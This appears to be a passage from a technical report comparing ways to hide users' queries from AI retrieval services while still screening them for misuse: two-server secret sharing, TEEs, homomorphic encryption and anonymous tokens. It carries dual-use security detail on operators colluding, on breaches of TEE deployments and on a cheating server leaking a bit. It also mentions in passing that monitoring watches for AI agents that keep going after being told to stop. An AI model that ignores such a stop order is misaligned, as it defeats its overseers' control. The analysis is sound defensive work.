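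The overhead is falling. *LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a system with smaller tagged keys that runs 1.49 to 2.69 times as fast as SHARK and cuts communication for BERT-base by two-thirds.

*Practical and Verifiable Encrypted Vector Search for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriANN, which comes closest to what a two-server retrieval service needs. VeriANN hides both the question and the collection, and it lets the user check that the servers performed the agreed search.

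Before any query arrives, VeriANN sorts the documents into buckets several times, each time in a different way that tends to put similar embeddings together. The user privately fetches the buckets that match the question, and the servers count how often each document appears in them. The documents with the highest counts are the results, so the servers don't have to compute similarity scores.

The servers count and select inside *authenticated garbled circuits*. In a garbled circuit, one party encrypts every step of a program so that another can run it without seeing the data. The authentication detects changes to the program or its results. The circuits also recompute the root of a Merkle tree over the stored index, and the user's computer compares this root with the published one. This single check is designed to cover the whole search and prevent selective failure.

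Hui and colleagues report that searches take seconds on collections of around a million documents, and that verification adds little time while a query is running. The search is approximate, like CoSecRAG's. The check covers only the document numbers the search returns, so the texts need their own protection when the user fetches them. The two servers must also not collude. VeriANN does not screen queries, but the servers could probably count hazardous documents inside the same circuits, where the existing checks would cover the count too.

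Other researchers are trying to remove the dealer. *Actively Secure Two-Party Function Secret Sharing with Dynamic Cross-Phase Verification* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how two servers can make and check function-secret-sharing keys together, even if one of them cheats. A key for 16-bit inputs took 5.7 milliseconds to generate and 3.3 milliseconds to check. At that speed, generating keys one after another for the 1.8 million comparisons in Ming and colleagues' search would take almost three hours, and comparing 64-bit numbers needs larger keys. The system was tested against seven kinds of tampering and caught six every time. It caught the seventh in 105 of 200 attempts, exactly those in which one hidden bit was 1, so a cheating server can learn that bit from whether the system stops.

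### What a flag can prove

Without authentication codes, a flag cannot justify a sanction. Either operator could have created it by changing one number, and neither the other operator nor the user could tell. If the provider runs one of the servers, it could have produced the evidence against its own customer. A guilty customer can also claim that it did, and nobody can prove otherwise. The provider might still use such a flag to refuse one request or to ask the customer for an explanation. It should not suspend an account or report anyone to the police because of the flag, or treat the absence of flags as evidence that an account is harmless.

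A dishonest server could also make an innocent user look like a liar when she appeals. The servers check an appeal by opening the stored embedding and comparing it with the question she reveals, and the dishonest server could change its share so that the two don't match. If the servers keep the tags along with the shares, they can detect the change and discard the comparison.

With codes and an honest dealer, a flag shows that the agreed test gave this result for the numbers the user sent. The codes can convince the two operators of this but mean little to an outsider, because the operators could forge any tag by combining their shares of the key. For an appeal or a court case, both operators should sign a record of the test, the account and the result as soon as the check succeeds, so that neither could invent a flag alone.

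## When the two servers pool their shares

If server A's operator sends its share, 61, to server B's operator, who holds 59, the second operator can add them modulo 97 and recover the secret, 23. Recovering the embedding of the lawyer's question takes 1,024 such additions, and attackers can often turn an embedding back into text. Neither operator has changed any of the numbers, so every authentication tag still matches and the lawyer receives the right documents.

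Pooling can also happen long after the search. One server's share of a question takes up about eight kilobytes, so its shares of a million questions fit on a memory stick. An employee who copies them today could sell them three years later to someone at the other company, who could then read all of those questions. Pooling also exposes the publisher's entire collection, which both servers store as shares for as long as the service runs.

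### What deleting the shares would change

If either server deletes its share after the search, the other's share is just a random number, and the two can no longer recover the question by pooling. Someone who later breaks into both servers, or gets their data through a court order, can recover only the queries still in progress.

The server has to delete its Beaver triples and comparison keys as well as its share of the embedding, along with any backups, and the dealer must delete its records. In the earlier multiplication, for example, both servers learned that 5 − 12 is 90 modulo 97. Anyone who has that number and both shares of the random helper, 70 and 39, can add the shares modulo 97 to get 12, then add 90 to get the secret 5.

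Deleting shares doesn't help if the operators pool them during the search, and outsiders can't verify that an operator kept no copy. Deletion also conflicts with some of the monitoring, because the servers need old shares to check an appeal or run a new test on past queries.

The servers can *refresh* the shares of numbers they must keep, such as flag counts and the publisher's documents. Server A adds a random number to its share and server B subtracts the same number. If the number is 10, then 61 and 59 become 71 and 49, which still add up to 23 modulo 97. A thief who stole 61 from server A in January and 49 from server B in March would get a useless 13. This works only if the servers delete the old shares.

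### How both shares can reach the same hands

The provider could buy the company that runs the second server. The software would keep running as before, but the same managers could then demand both servers' shares. A contract could require the second operator to delete everything before such a sale.

Even without a sale, two servers may be less separate than they look. In *Reflections on trusting distributed trust*, Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022) describe a developer who splits users' secret keys between machines rented from different cloud companies. The developer still administers all the machines, so an attacker who steals the developer's credentials can recover every key.

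Two independent organisations have a similar problem if they rent from the same cloud company, because that company controls the hardware under both servers. The designers of a system for COVID-19 statistics avoided this by putting one server on Amazon's cloud and the other on Google's. Geoghegan (2022) explains in *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* that this created a different risk. A program on Amazon's cloud had to exchange credentials four times before it could fetch a file from Google's, and a mistake in any of the settings could have left a security hole.

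Distance between the servers also slows them down. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2025) describes long-distance communication as a barrier to demanding computations, and explores placing the separate parties' machines close together on a fast network. Screening with a small language model involves roughly half a minute of delay between Singapore and Hong Kong, where each round trip takes 33 milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds per round trip, the delay would be about a minute and a half. But two machines in one building may share a landlord, technicians and a police force, any of whom might be able to gain access to both.

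A software developer anywhere can undo the separation if both operators install its updates, because one malicious update can make both servers send their shares to the same address. A contractor who maintains both systems could do the same, as could an intruder who breaks into both.

A government could order both operators to hand over their shares. If both had to comply, the user would not be protected, even though each operator could truthfully say it holds only random numbers. Whether a court can also make an operator start saving shares, or keep the order secret, depends on the country.

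In the last route, which involves neither operator, an eavesdropper gets both shares by recording and decrypting the lawyer's connections to both servers. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so it is unclear whether the weaknesses affect such connections. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public, and the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected.

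The shares don't depend on that cryptography. An eavesdropper who can decrypt only one connection learns nothing about the question, so moving even one connection to the new standards would help. But this wouldn't protect traffic that someone has already recorded, and neither would deleting the shares from both servers.

### What keeps the servers apart in existing systems

Ming and colleagues take their reasons for assuming that the servers will not collude from an earlier paper by Microsoft researchers. Collusion may be physically infeasible, too costly, illegal or against the parties' business interests, and attackers who break into different systems separately may be unable to coordinate. These are reasons to trust a particular pair of operators, but none of them is part of the protocol.

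Ming and colleagues also point to two products, neither of which relies on two independent companies. One is Secure Value Recovery, which the messaging service Signal uses to protect secrets that users may need to recover. Its third version, SVR3, splits secrets among different manufacturers' hardware, hosted by different cloud companies. Ming and colleagues attribute the use of different manufacturers' hardware to the second version, SVR2, but Signal built that on Intel's SGX, a type of trusted execution environment (TEE). Signal has rolled out part of SVR3 to millions of users. This protects them if one type of hardware turns out to be insecure, but a single organisation still designs and deploys the system.

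The other product is Coinbase's Wallet as a Service, which divides the work between Coinbase's server and the user's own device. This is attractive for privacy because the user has no reason to collude against herself. A law firm could similarly run the second server for its own searches. For 131,072 documents, its share of the embeddings would take only about one gigabyte. But the firm and the provider could then pool their shares to copy the publisher's collection. The firm would also run half of the misuse test on its own queries. Authentication codes would stop it from changing the result, but it could make the test fail whenever it liked.

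Divvi Up is a closer precedent. The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the American nonprofit behind the web certificate service Let's Encrypt, runs it to collect statistics with methods based on Prio. Firefox, for example, splits each measurement into two shares and sends one to Divvi Up and the other to Mozilla, the browser's developer. Each server adds up the shares it receives from many users, and Mozilla combines only the totals.

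Jones and Geoghegan (2026) report in *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* that Divvi Up has run for more than three years and processed over 4.5 billion reports. They say the hardest obstacle was finding an independent organisation to run the second server. Dauterman and colleagues noticed similar difficulties elsewhere. For example, Meta initially needed months to connect each new advertiser to a joint ad-measurement system.

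Divvi Up shows that two organisations can run such a service at large scale for years. It doesn't show that they would resist a strong temptation to collude, because a single Firefox measurement is worth little to anyone. A law firm's questions about a planned takeover could be worth millions to a trader.

### Who would run and pay for the second server

An AI provider could hire a nonprofit, a cloud company or an auditing firm. The publisher would be a poor choice if it is already the dealer, since no organisation should fill both roles.

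Apple already depends on a separation of roles for some AI requests. Its Private Cloud Compute uses Oblivious HTTP, in which a relay sees only the sender of a message and a gateway sees only the content. As Divvi Up explains, the two must not collude. The relay only forwards messages, whereas the second operator of a retrieval service would have to store half of the collection, do half of every search and approve misuse tests.

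Running a server for simple statistics is cheap. Geoghegan and Jones (2026) estimate in their slides for *Production Multi-Party Computation via DAP* that cloud costs are about $2,000 a month for 100 million reports a week, or less than five dollars per million reports. A search takes much more computation. If a 48-core machine rents for two dollars an hour, computing a million searches of 131,072 documents costs about $420 at the speed Ming and colleagues measured, roughly 90 times as much as a million reports. Data transfer, staff and the dealer's work would add to that cost.

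The provider would probably pay and pass the expense on to its customers. Running such a service independently may not pay for itself. According to ISRG's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), Divvi Up brought in 9% of the organisation's income from January to October but accounted for 19.2% of its spending. Grants have helped close such gaps. The Internet Society Foundation gave $350,000 for work on Divvi Up in 2024 and 2025, and ISRG's *Divvi Up Receives Funding from Internet Society Foundation and Meta* announced earlier support from the foundation and Meta.

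ISRG also has ties to its customers. Its ten-member board includes people from Mozilla and Amazon Web Services, though it also has members from the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Such ties are not evidence of collusion, but a law firm choosing a retrieval service should ask about them, and about how much of the second operator's income comes from the provider.

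Customers might prefer to choose the second operator themselves. *A New Paradigm for Server-Aided MPC* presents a framework in which each participant picks its own servers and decides how many of them would have to collude to expose its data. Its two protocols show that this is possible but aren't designed for speed. In retrieval, every operator a customer chose would need a share of the publisher's documents, so the publisher would have to approve the choices.

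### Adding more servers

A service with more than two servers can set a *threshold*, the number of shares needed to read a query. Suppose that each server has a 5% chance per year of leaking its shares and is offline 1% of the time, and that these events are independent. The table also includes an additional 1% chance that one cause, such as a bad software update, exposes every server.

| Servers | Shares needed to read a query | Yearly chance of exposure | With the shared cause | Expected time offline per year |
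|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 5.95% | 3.7 days |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25% | 1.25% | 7.3 days |
| 3 | 2 | 0.73% | 1.72% | 2.6 hours |
| 3 | 3 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 10.8 days |
| 5 | 3 | 0.12% | 1.11% | 5 minutes |

With three servers and a threshold of two, the service can survive the failure of one server, but a query is about three times as likely to leak as with two servers, because there are three possible pairs. If all three shares are needed, leaks become very rare, but one broken server stops the service. IBM Research describes this arrangement, in which an attacker who breaches two of three organisations learns nothing. Five servers with a threshold of three leak less often than two servers and tolerate failures better, but the provider would have to find four independent operators when finding one is already difficult.

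The shared cause matters more than the number of servers. With it, adding a third server reduces the risk only from 1.25% to 1.01%, even if all three shares are necessary. A provider with two servers would gain more by giving them different software, staff and cloud companies than by adding a third that has all of these in common with them.

The offline times assume the service can continue whenever enough servers are running to reach the threshold. This is possible with suitably prepared Beaver triples, but PRAG's multiplication method always needs all three servers. Ming and colleagues chose two servers so they could use efficient cryptographic tools designed for two, such as their comparison keys, which would not work unchanged with three.

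### Separate countries and audits

Placing the servers in different countries prevents a single court from compelling both operators directly. It helps less if the governments cooperate, or if one operator has a parent company or important staff in the other country.

An auditor can check who owns each operator, who holds its passwords and which cloud company it uses. These checks would find many cases where the operators are poorly separated, but they cannot show whether someone has already copied the shares.

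Dauterman and colleagues propose a technical audit that users' software can repeat whenever it connects:

1. The developer publishes the program, and servers run it inside TEEs from different manufacturers. One server, run by the developer, can do without this hardware.
2. Each TEE certifies a hash of the program it is running and keeps a log of every version, to which it can only add entries.
3. The user's software asks for the hashes and logs and checks that they match each other and the published program.

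For hidden retrieval, the lawyer's software could refuse to send a query if a server was running an unknown program, such as one that forwards its shares. This would protect her before the search, which no check on the numbers can do. But the audit doesn't detect a bug or a well-hidden backdoor in the published program. A developer who can release updates can also add a backdoor later, so Dauterman and colleagues suggest that very sensitive services might give up updates. The provider then couldn't fix security holes or improve any misuse test in the program.

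### Making a leaked share incriminating

*Traceable secret sharing* is meant to deter operators from selling their shares. Suppose server A's operator sells a device containing its share, 61. The buyer enters server B's share, 59, and the device displays the secret, 23. An investigator with the device can enter 0 instead, and it will display 61, which points to server A. A careful seller could make the device respond only when the result looked like a real question, so a practical scheme needs subtler tests.

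The evidence would have to rule out other suspects, including the lawyer. Her computer created both shares, so she could have built the same device to frame the operator.

Tracing also fails when both operators take part. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (2026) covers tracing only for groups with too few shares to reconstruct the secret, because a larger group can leak the secret itself and leave nothing useful to trace. The paper studies secrets held in quantum systems, but the same limitation applies to ordinary numbers. With two servers, tracing could therefore expose one operator that offers its shares for sale. If both operators privately pool their shares and sell the lawyer's question as plain text, nothing in the text identifies either of them.

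### Pooling shares for an investigation

The operators could also agree in advance to pool shares in certain cases, such as when a court issues a warrant or an account meets the conditions of a published policy. An investigator would name the account, the period and the reason. Each operator would check the request separately and send its shares of the requested queries directly to the investigator, so neither operator could read the queries. The operators would publish the number of queries opened and notify the user once the investigation allowed it.

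If the servers pooled their shares only after someone gave a reason to suspect an account, human reviewers could do much of the investigation that hidden queries otherwise prevent. They could see whether someone who had triggered 14 flags was a security engineer or preparing an attack. This would also expose fewer innocent people than automatically opening every flagged query. The second operator could refuse a request to pool shares, just as it can refuse to run a misuse test.

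The main argument against pooling is that the operators would have to keep the shares. If a law firm makes 300 searches a day, anyone who obtained both sets of shares after 30 days could read 9,000 of its questions. The operators would also have working software for combining shares, which would make secret collusion easier. As with Apple's photo matching, a government could demand access for more and more purposes, and an operator could no longer say that it had nothing to hand over.

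The servers could keep much less. After the misuse test, they would multiply the question by the hidden flag, as they do when they open only flagged questions, but save the resulting shares instead of sending them to the provider. They would then delete the original shares and the prepared values. Until an investigation opened the saved shares, neither operator would know which held a flagged question and which held only zeros. At Llama Guard's false-positive rate, a thief who stole all the saved shares could read about 165 of the firm's 9,000 questions.

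The drawback is that investigators could never read a harmful question the test had missed, even with a warrant. They would also need the question's text, which a dishonest user could have falsified.

Saving only flagged questions seems a better compromise than keeping everything, provided the test is rarely wrong and customers know about the arrangement before they sign up. It still relies on both operators to delete the rest. A firm that cannot accept any stored questions would need a service in which at least one operator immediately deletes all its shares. The provider would then have only the flags for monitoring misuse.

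## Other ways to hide prompts and still screen them

A provider that cannot find a trustworthy second operator can still hide the lawyer's question from its own staff by using special hardware, which needs only one operator. Several AI companies already hide prompts this way.

### Sealed hardware

In a trusted execution environment (TEE), a program can work on unencrypted text without the computer's owner being able to read it. The processor encrypts the program's memory and prevents all other software, including the operating system, from accessing it. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper on running AI models this way, the hardware also disables debugging tools, which an administrator could otherwise use to pause the program and inspect its data.

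This isolation would not help if the program itself sent the lawyer's question to someone. The hardware therefore also provides *attestation*, a signed certificate of which software is running. As the machine starts, it computes a hash of each piece of software before loading it, and mixes that hash into a running value. Suppose it multiplies the old value by 10, adds the new hash and reduces the result modulo 97:

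| Software | Hash | Running value | Running value if an altered operating system has the hash 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Operating system | 52 | 95 | 96 |
| Search program | 33 | 13 | 23 |

The chip signs the final value with a key that its manufacturer built in. The lawyer's computer has 13 on record as the approved software's value, so it sends nothing to a machine that reports 23. If the value is 13, her computer encrypts the question so that only the TEE can decrypt it. Real hashes are so long that nobody can find altered software that produces the approved value.

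Large models run on graphics processors, which are separate chips, so the protection has to cover them too. Some, such as NVIDIA's H100, can isolate and attest their own work. Engineers can also attach a graphics processor without these features to the main processor's TEE.

Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a TEE separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the person whose data it processes. The lawyer no longer has to trust the provider's staff, but she does have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever checked the software.

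In return, the search can run at nearly its ordinary speed, because the program inside the TEE can read the question and use an index that skips most documents. The program can also run any misuse classifier, including a large language model, and compare a question with earlier ones if it keeps an encrypted history. But investigators can read a flagged question only if the program has a built-in way to release it or the customer hands it over, and analysts cannot browse the questions for new kinds of abuse.

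With attested software, the provider can change the misuse test without asking anyone, whereas in the two-server design it needs the second operator's cooperation. But changing the software changes its hash, so the lawyer's computer can detect the change and stop sending queries. This protects her only if someone has examined the new version.

### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing limits who holds prompts and answers and who learns the result of screening them. Customers with zero data retention keep their prompts and answers on their own infrastructure. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. In both cases, automated systems review related requests together to look for people who repeatedly probe the safeguards or coordinate across accounts, and for AI agents that continue after someone tells them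 to stop.

When the systems find something, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the alert, and can act against the account on that basis. The customer receives the full alert, investigates it, and may show OpenAI the text to appeal. The legal exception for suspected child abuse images still applies.

This arrangement preserves much more monitoring than two-server retrieval does. The software can link requests using their full text, and a person can investigate, though that person works for the customer. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said that OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the vendor the alert, while Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate for itself. Anthropic's 30-day rule was new at the time, and Anthropic has since offered customers a similar arrangement. Gogia thought the architecture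 was feasible but would be hard to verify.

Like a customer's own gateway, this works against a rogue employee but not against a customer that is a front for criminals. OpenAI could still close the account, but it would have no text to show the police.

The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* names Microsoft and Databricks among the early testers, citing Bloomberg, and notes that the system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans. OpenAI planned to begin a wider rollout in September and has since published a white paper. The system is now one of two parts of Private Intelligence, a package for businesses that OpenAI introduced on September 29.

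### Running the model inside a TEE

The other part of the package is Private Inference, which runs the model itself in attested hardware. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on November 25 that a small group of customers had begun testing it. According to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026), even OpenAI's engineers should be unable to read a prompt while the model processes it. The company is still adding the necessary hardware and has given no date for general release.

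It has not published a price either, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026). The same article reports that Anthropic charges nothing for its customer-storage system, but customers pay their cloud company for storage and traffic.

Frontier models are hard to run on shares partly because their weights are trade secrets, and TEEs help with this problem too. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the model's owner can hide the weights from the cloud company while the user hides the prompt from both. They cite a report by the research organisation RAND that strongly recommends such hardware to protect the weights of dangerous models, which state-backed hackers might try to steal.

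Meta already uses TEEs for private messages. *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (Meta, 2025) describes a system for optional AI features, such as message summaries, that is meant to hide the messages from Meta itself.

### How TEEs fail in practice

Before the WhatsApp system launched, Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to audit it. The auditors found several flaws that broke its privacy protections, and Meta fixed them all. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warns that every input the hardware does not measure can become a vulnerability. Suppose the search program reads a setting at startup for where to send error reports. If the hash covers the program but not the setting, the operator can redirect those reports to itself while the lawyer's computer still receives the approved value of 13.

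Smaller companies have had worse problems. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes three recent cases:

- **Phala** runs models only in TEEs. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to various AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to such providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including Phala. The breached Phala server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the attack also relied on a break-in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE.
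- **NEAR AI** used a program for serving models that had an administrative function without a password. A second bug, in NEAR AI's own software, let outside requests reach it. In early November, an attacker used the two flaws to run malicious code.
- **Venice** resells access to models in TEEs. The key for encrypting each answer travels outside the encrypted part of the request and passes through Venice's server. Anyone who controlled that server could substitute their own key and read the answers.

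The hardware's isolation did not fail in any of these cases. Miller thinks proper use of the TEE would have stopped the attack on Phala. At NEAR AI, the certificate could accurately describe software that had a vulnerability. An attacker who can run code where the prompts are readable could probably also suppress or invent flags.

Checking the software is hard even when all of it is public. The company teemoon reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's software images and noted the missing password in August, but missed both bugs that the attacker later combined. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, failed to find the flaw at Venice. Professionals had audited only one shared component of the software these three services depend on, in 2025. The two-server design also needs correct software, but a bug at one operator normally exposes only random-looking shares, while a bug in a TEE can expose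 every question that passes through it.

These cases show how TEEs fail, but not how often. The three providers that OpenRouter disconnected handled at most 0.5% of its traffic, and OpenAI and Meta have much larger security teams.

### The objection from encrypted messaging

Services such as Signal and WhatsApp use *end-to-end encryption*, which means only the people in a conversation can read it. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) contrast the mathematical guarantee of encryption with the less clear situation once companies add AI to messaging apps. They are less worried about AI features that run entirely on the user's phone. In separate guidance, the EFF wants on-device AI features to have no access to encrypted conversations unless users opt in, and it wants users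 to have an accessible way to switch the features off.

*AI Assistants*, an article in the newsletter nyudetail that summarises a research paper, concludes that TEEs are a significant improvement over processing readable text on an ordinary server but cannot replace end-to-end encryption. Its reasons are that encryption and secure hardware rely on different suppliers and can fail in different ways, and that researchers still regularly find *side-channel attacks*, which deduce secrets from physical traces such as timing or power use.

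This objection is weaker for hosted retrieval. Two friends can exchange messages without any company's computer reading them, so a TEE adds a new risk. A lawyer who uses a hosted search service already shows the provider her question, so a TEE would reduce her exposure. But if she uses the two-server design, moving her question into a TEE would increase her exposure, because a machine outside her control would hold the readable text.

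### Does private monitoring amount to surveillance?

Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal, objects to the monitoring itself. In an interview reported in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026), he said AI companies score everything their users do for "badness" and send the worst of it to human reviewers. He called the result "larger and more efficient than any other mass surveillance machinery in history". Marlinspike has a long record on privacy, but he also has a commercial interest in the argument because he runs Confer, an AI chat service whose conversations, he said, only the user can read.

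He would rather have AI companies monitor the models, by training narrow models that each recognise one kind of bad behaviour and using them to check the general-purpose ones. This might catch an agent that ignores an order to stop, which Private Safety Processing also aims to do. It would be less effective against a person who uses an obedient model to plan a crime. A document search has no tendencies of its own to monitor, so for retrieval his proposal would leave queries unchecked.

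Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that there is no need to choose between visibility and privacy. He says that encryption, TEEs and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access, and that, unlike a written policy, they provide guarantees users can audit.

These tools address half of Marlinspike's complaint, since they can keep people from reading the prompts, but software still scores every request. Whether that counts as surveillance depends largely on what happens after the scoring. If the system blocks a request and keeps no record of it, a government has little to demand. But if it keeps weeks of history and sends alerts, a single change to the test could turn it to another purpose, as critics said of Apple's photo matching. Attestation would help if the provider published the test or let outsiders approve it. If the weights stay secret, users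 can only confirm that the test has not changed.

Tetali's case is weakest for appeals and investigations, because no hardware can remove the need for someone to read the text.

### One server that calculates on encrypted text

Homomorphic encryption, the technique behind Min and colleagues' guardrail, needs neither a second operator nor special hardware.

A simplified version for single bits works as follows. The lawyer's computer chooses a secret odd number, say 1,001. To encrypt a bit, it adds a small random even number, called *noise*, and then a random multiple of 1,001. To decrypt, it divides by 1,001 and looks at the remainder, which is odd for 1 and even for 0. The server can multiply two encrypted bits without knowing the secret number:

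| Number | Encrypted value | Remainder | Decrypted bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 7,014 | 7 | 1 |
| Second bit | 4,009 | 5 | 1 |
| Their product | 28,119,126 | 35 | 1 |
| The product multiplied by itself | about 791 trillion | 224 | 0 (wrong) |

The last answer should be 1. But 35 × 35 is 1,225, which is more than 1,001, so dividing by 1,001 leaves 224, an even number. Real systems use far larger numbers, and many periodically refresh the encrypted values to reduce the noise, both of which make homomorphic encryption slow. In 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic considered it too immature to run AI models at the necessary scale and speed. Min and colleagues have since run a language model and a guardrail under homomorphic encryption, but private search with it is still much slower than with two servers.

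The lawyer needs to trust only the makers of her own device and software to keep her question secret. Someone who breaks into the server finds only encrypted numbers.

The same strength limits monitoring, because the server can compute a flag and act on it but only the user can decrypt it. To learn the flag, the provider would have to ask the user, who could lie unless she also proved that she had decrypted it correctly. In the two-server design, the operators can agree to open a flag to the provider.

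The server could still link requests to some extent. It could keep the flag counters encrypted and refuse all further requests once an account passed the limit. The provider would never know this had happened, so it could not close the account or warn the police. It would also have no text or flag to give an investigator, and no data for learning about new kinds of abuse.

### Hiding the sender instead of the question

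A provider can also read every question without knowing who sent it. The user's software encrypts the question for the provider and sends it through a relay run by another company, as in Apple's Private Cloud Compute.

The provider still needs to know that the sender is a paying customer within her limit. *Anonymous credentials* make this possible. Before searching, the lawyer logs in and collects a supply of tokens, say 300 a day, which the provider signs without seeing them. In this small example, the provider publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret:

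1. Her computer chooses a random token, 5, and a random disguise, 2. It multiplies 5 by 2³ and gets 40, or 7 modulo 33.
2. It sends the 7 from her account. The provider signs it by raising it to its secret power, 7, which gives 28 modulo 33.
3. Her computer divides 28 by the disguise and gets 14, which is a valid signature for the token.
4. Later, it sends a question through the relay with the token 5 and the signature 14. The provider calculates 14³, which is 2,744, or 5 modulo 33. This matches the token, so the provider accepts the question and records the token as spent.

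The provider saw only 7 and 28 when it signed the token. It now sees 5 and 14, and it cannot link the two pairs because a different token with another disguise would also have produced 7. A dishonest provider could still recognize the lawyer's tokens by signing them with a key it uses for nobody else, so her software must check that everyone receives the same public numbers.

The method needs very little computation and leaves most monitoring intact. The provider can block requests, match known harmful items, limit request rates and study its traffic for new kinds of abuse. Reviewers can read a flagged question, but they can't look up what else its sender has asked. In Houze's example, the two conversations would seem to come from two different people. The provider can still link messages within a conversation if each new message includes the earlier ones.

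The provider could punish misuse without learning who the customer is. It could give each customer one token at a time and replace it only after a harmless request. A customer who sent a harmful request would lose access, at least until they opened another account. If the test wrongly flagged a request, the customer could appeal by showing the question, but would give up their anonymity.

A relay suits a patient who is embarrassed to ask about a disease. It gives much less protection to a lawyer whose question names two companies planning a merger, because the question itself is the secret. The provider may also be able to guess who sent it.

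### Comparing and combining the methods

The two-server entry in this table assumes authentication codes, an honest dealer and a repaired version of Ming and colleagues' search.

| Method | Whom the user must trust | What one breach exposes | Which monitoring remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers | The operators and the dealer not to collude | Nothing readable | Blocking, matching, rate limits and simple linking; people can investigate only if someone opens the query | A second operator, slower searches and prepared random values |
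| TEE | The chip's maker and whoever checks the software | Every question the TEE processes during the breach, and any history it can decrypt | All automated tasks; people need a built-in release or the customer's help | Special hardware and repeated audits |
| Customer-held storage with automated review | The provider, to handle readable text as promised | The customer's stored history, or text under review | All automated tasks; the customer investigates | Storage and the customer's own investigators |
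| One server with homomorphic encryption | Nobody except the makers of the user's device and software | Only encrypted numbers | Rate limits and blocking; the provider learns no flags | By far the most computation |
| Relay with anonymous tokens | The relay and the provider not to collude | Questions without names, or names without questions | Everything that does not require linking requests to a person | A relay operator, but little computation |

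Combining methods helps most when an attacker would have to defeat both. If the two servers ran inside TEEs from different manufacturers, much as Dauterman and colleagues propose, the operators would find it harder to pool their shares, because neither could read its own. A TEE could also do the dealer's work, so the service would not need a third organisation. An attacker who broke into that TEE would learn the masks but would still need the opened numbers from one of the servers.

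Meta's WhatsApp system combines a TEE with a relay. According to sysdesign-wiki, a collection of notes on system design, it also uses anonymous credentials and a public record of the software that runs in the TEE. An attacker who broke into one machine would have trouble finding a particular person's messages. The ACLU, an American civil-liberties group, says such a system must guarantee three things at once: data cannot leave the machine, the software is what the user expects, and the user can check this from outside.

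Anonymous tokens would also work with two-server retrieval. Hiding network addresses would normally prevent the provider from limiting each customer's queries, but the servers could still enforce a limit by requiring a token for every search. They would have to give up the shared counters, because they could no longer tell which account a flag belonged to.

Other combinations would weaken the protection. For example, a provider might keep the two-server search but send the question's text to a TEE for screening by a large language model. The screening would improve, but anyone who broke into the TEE could read the question without compromising either server.
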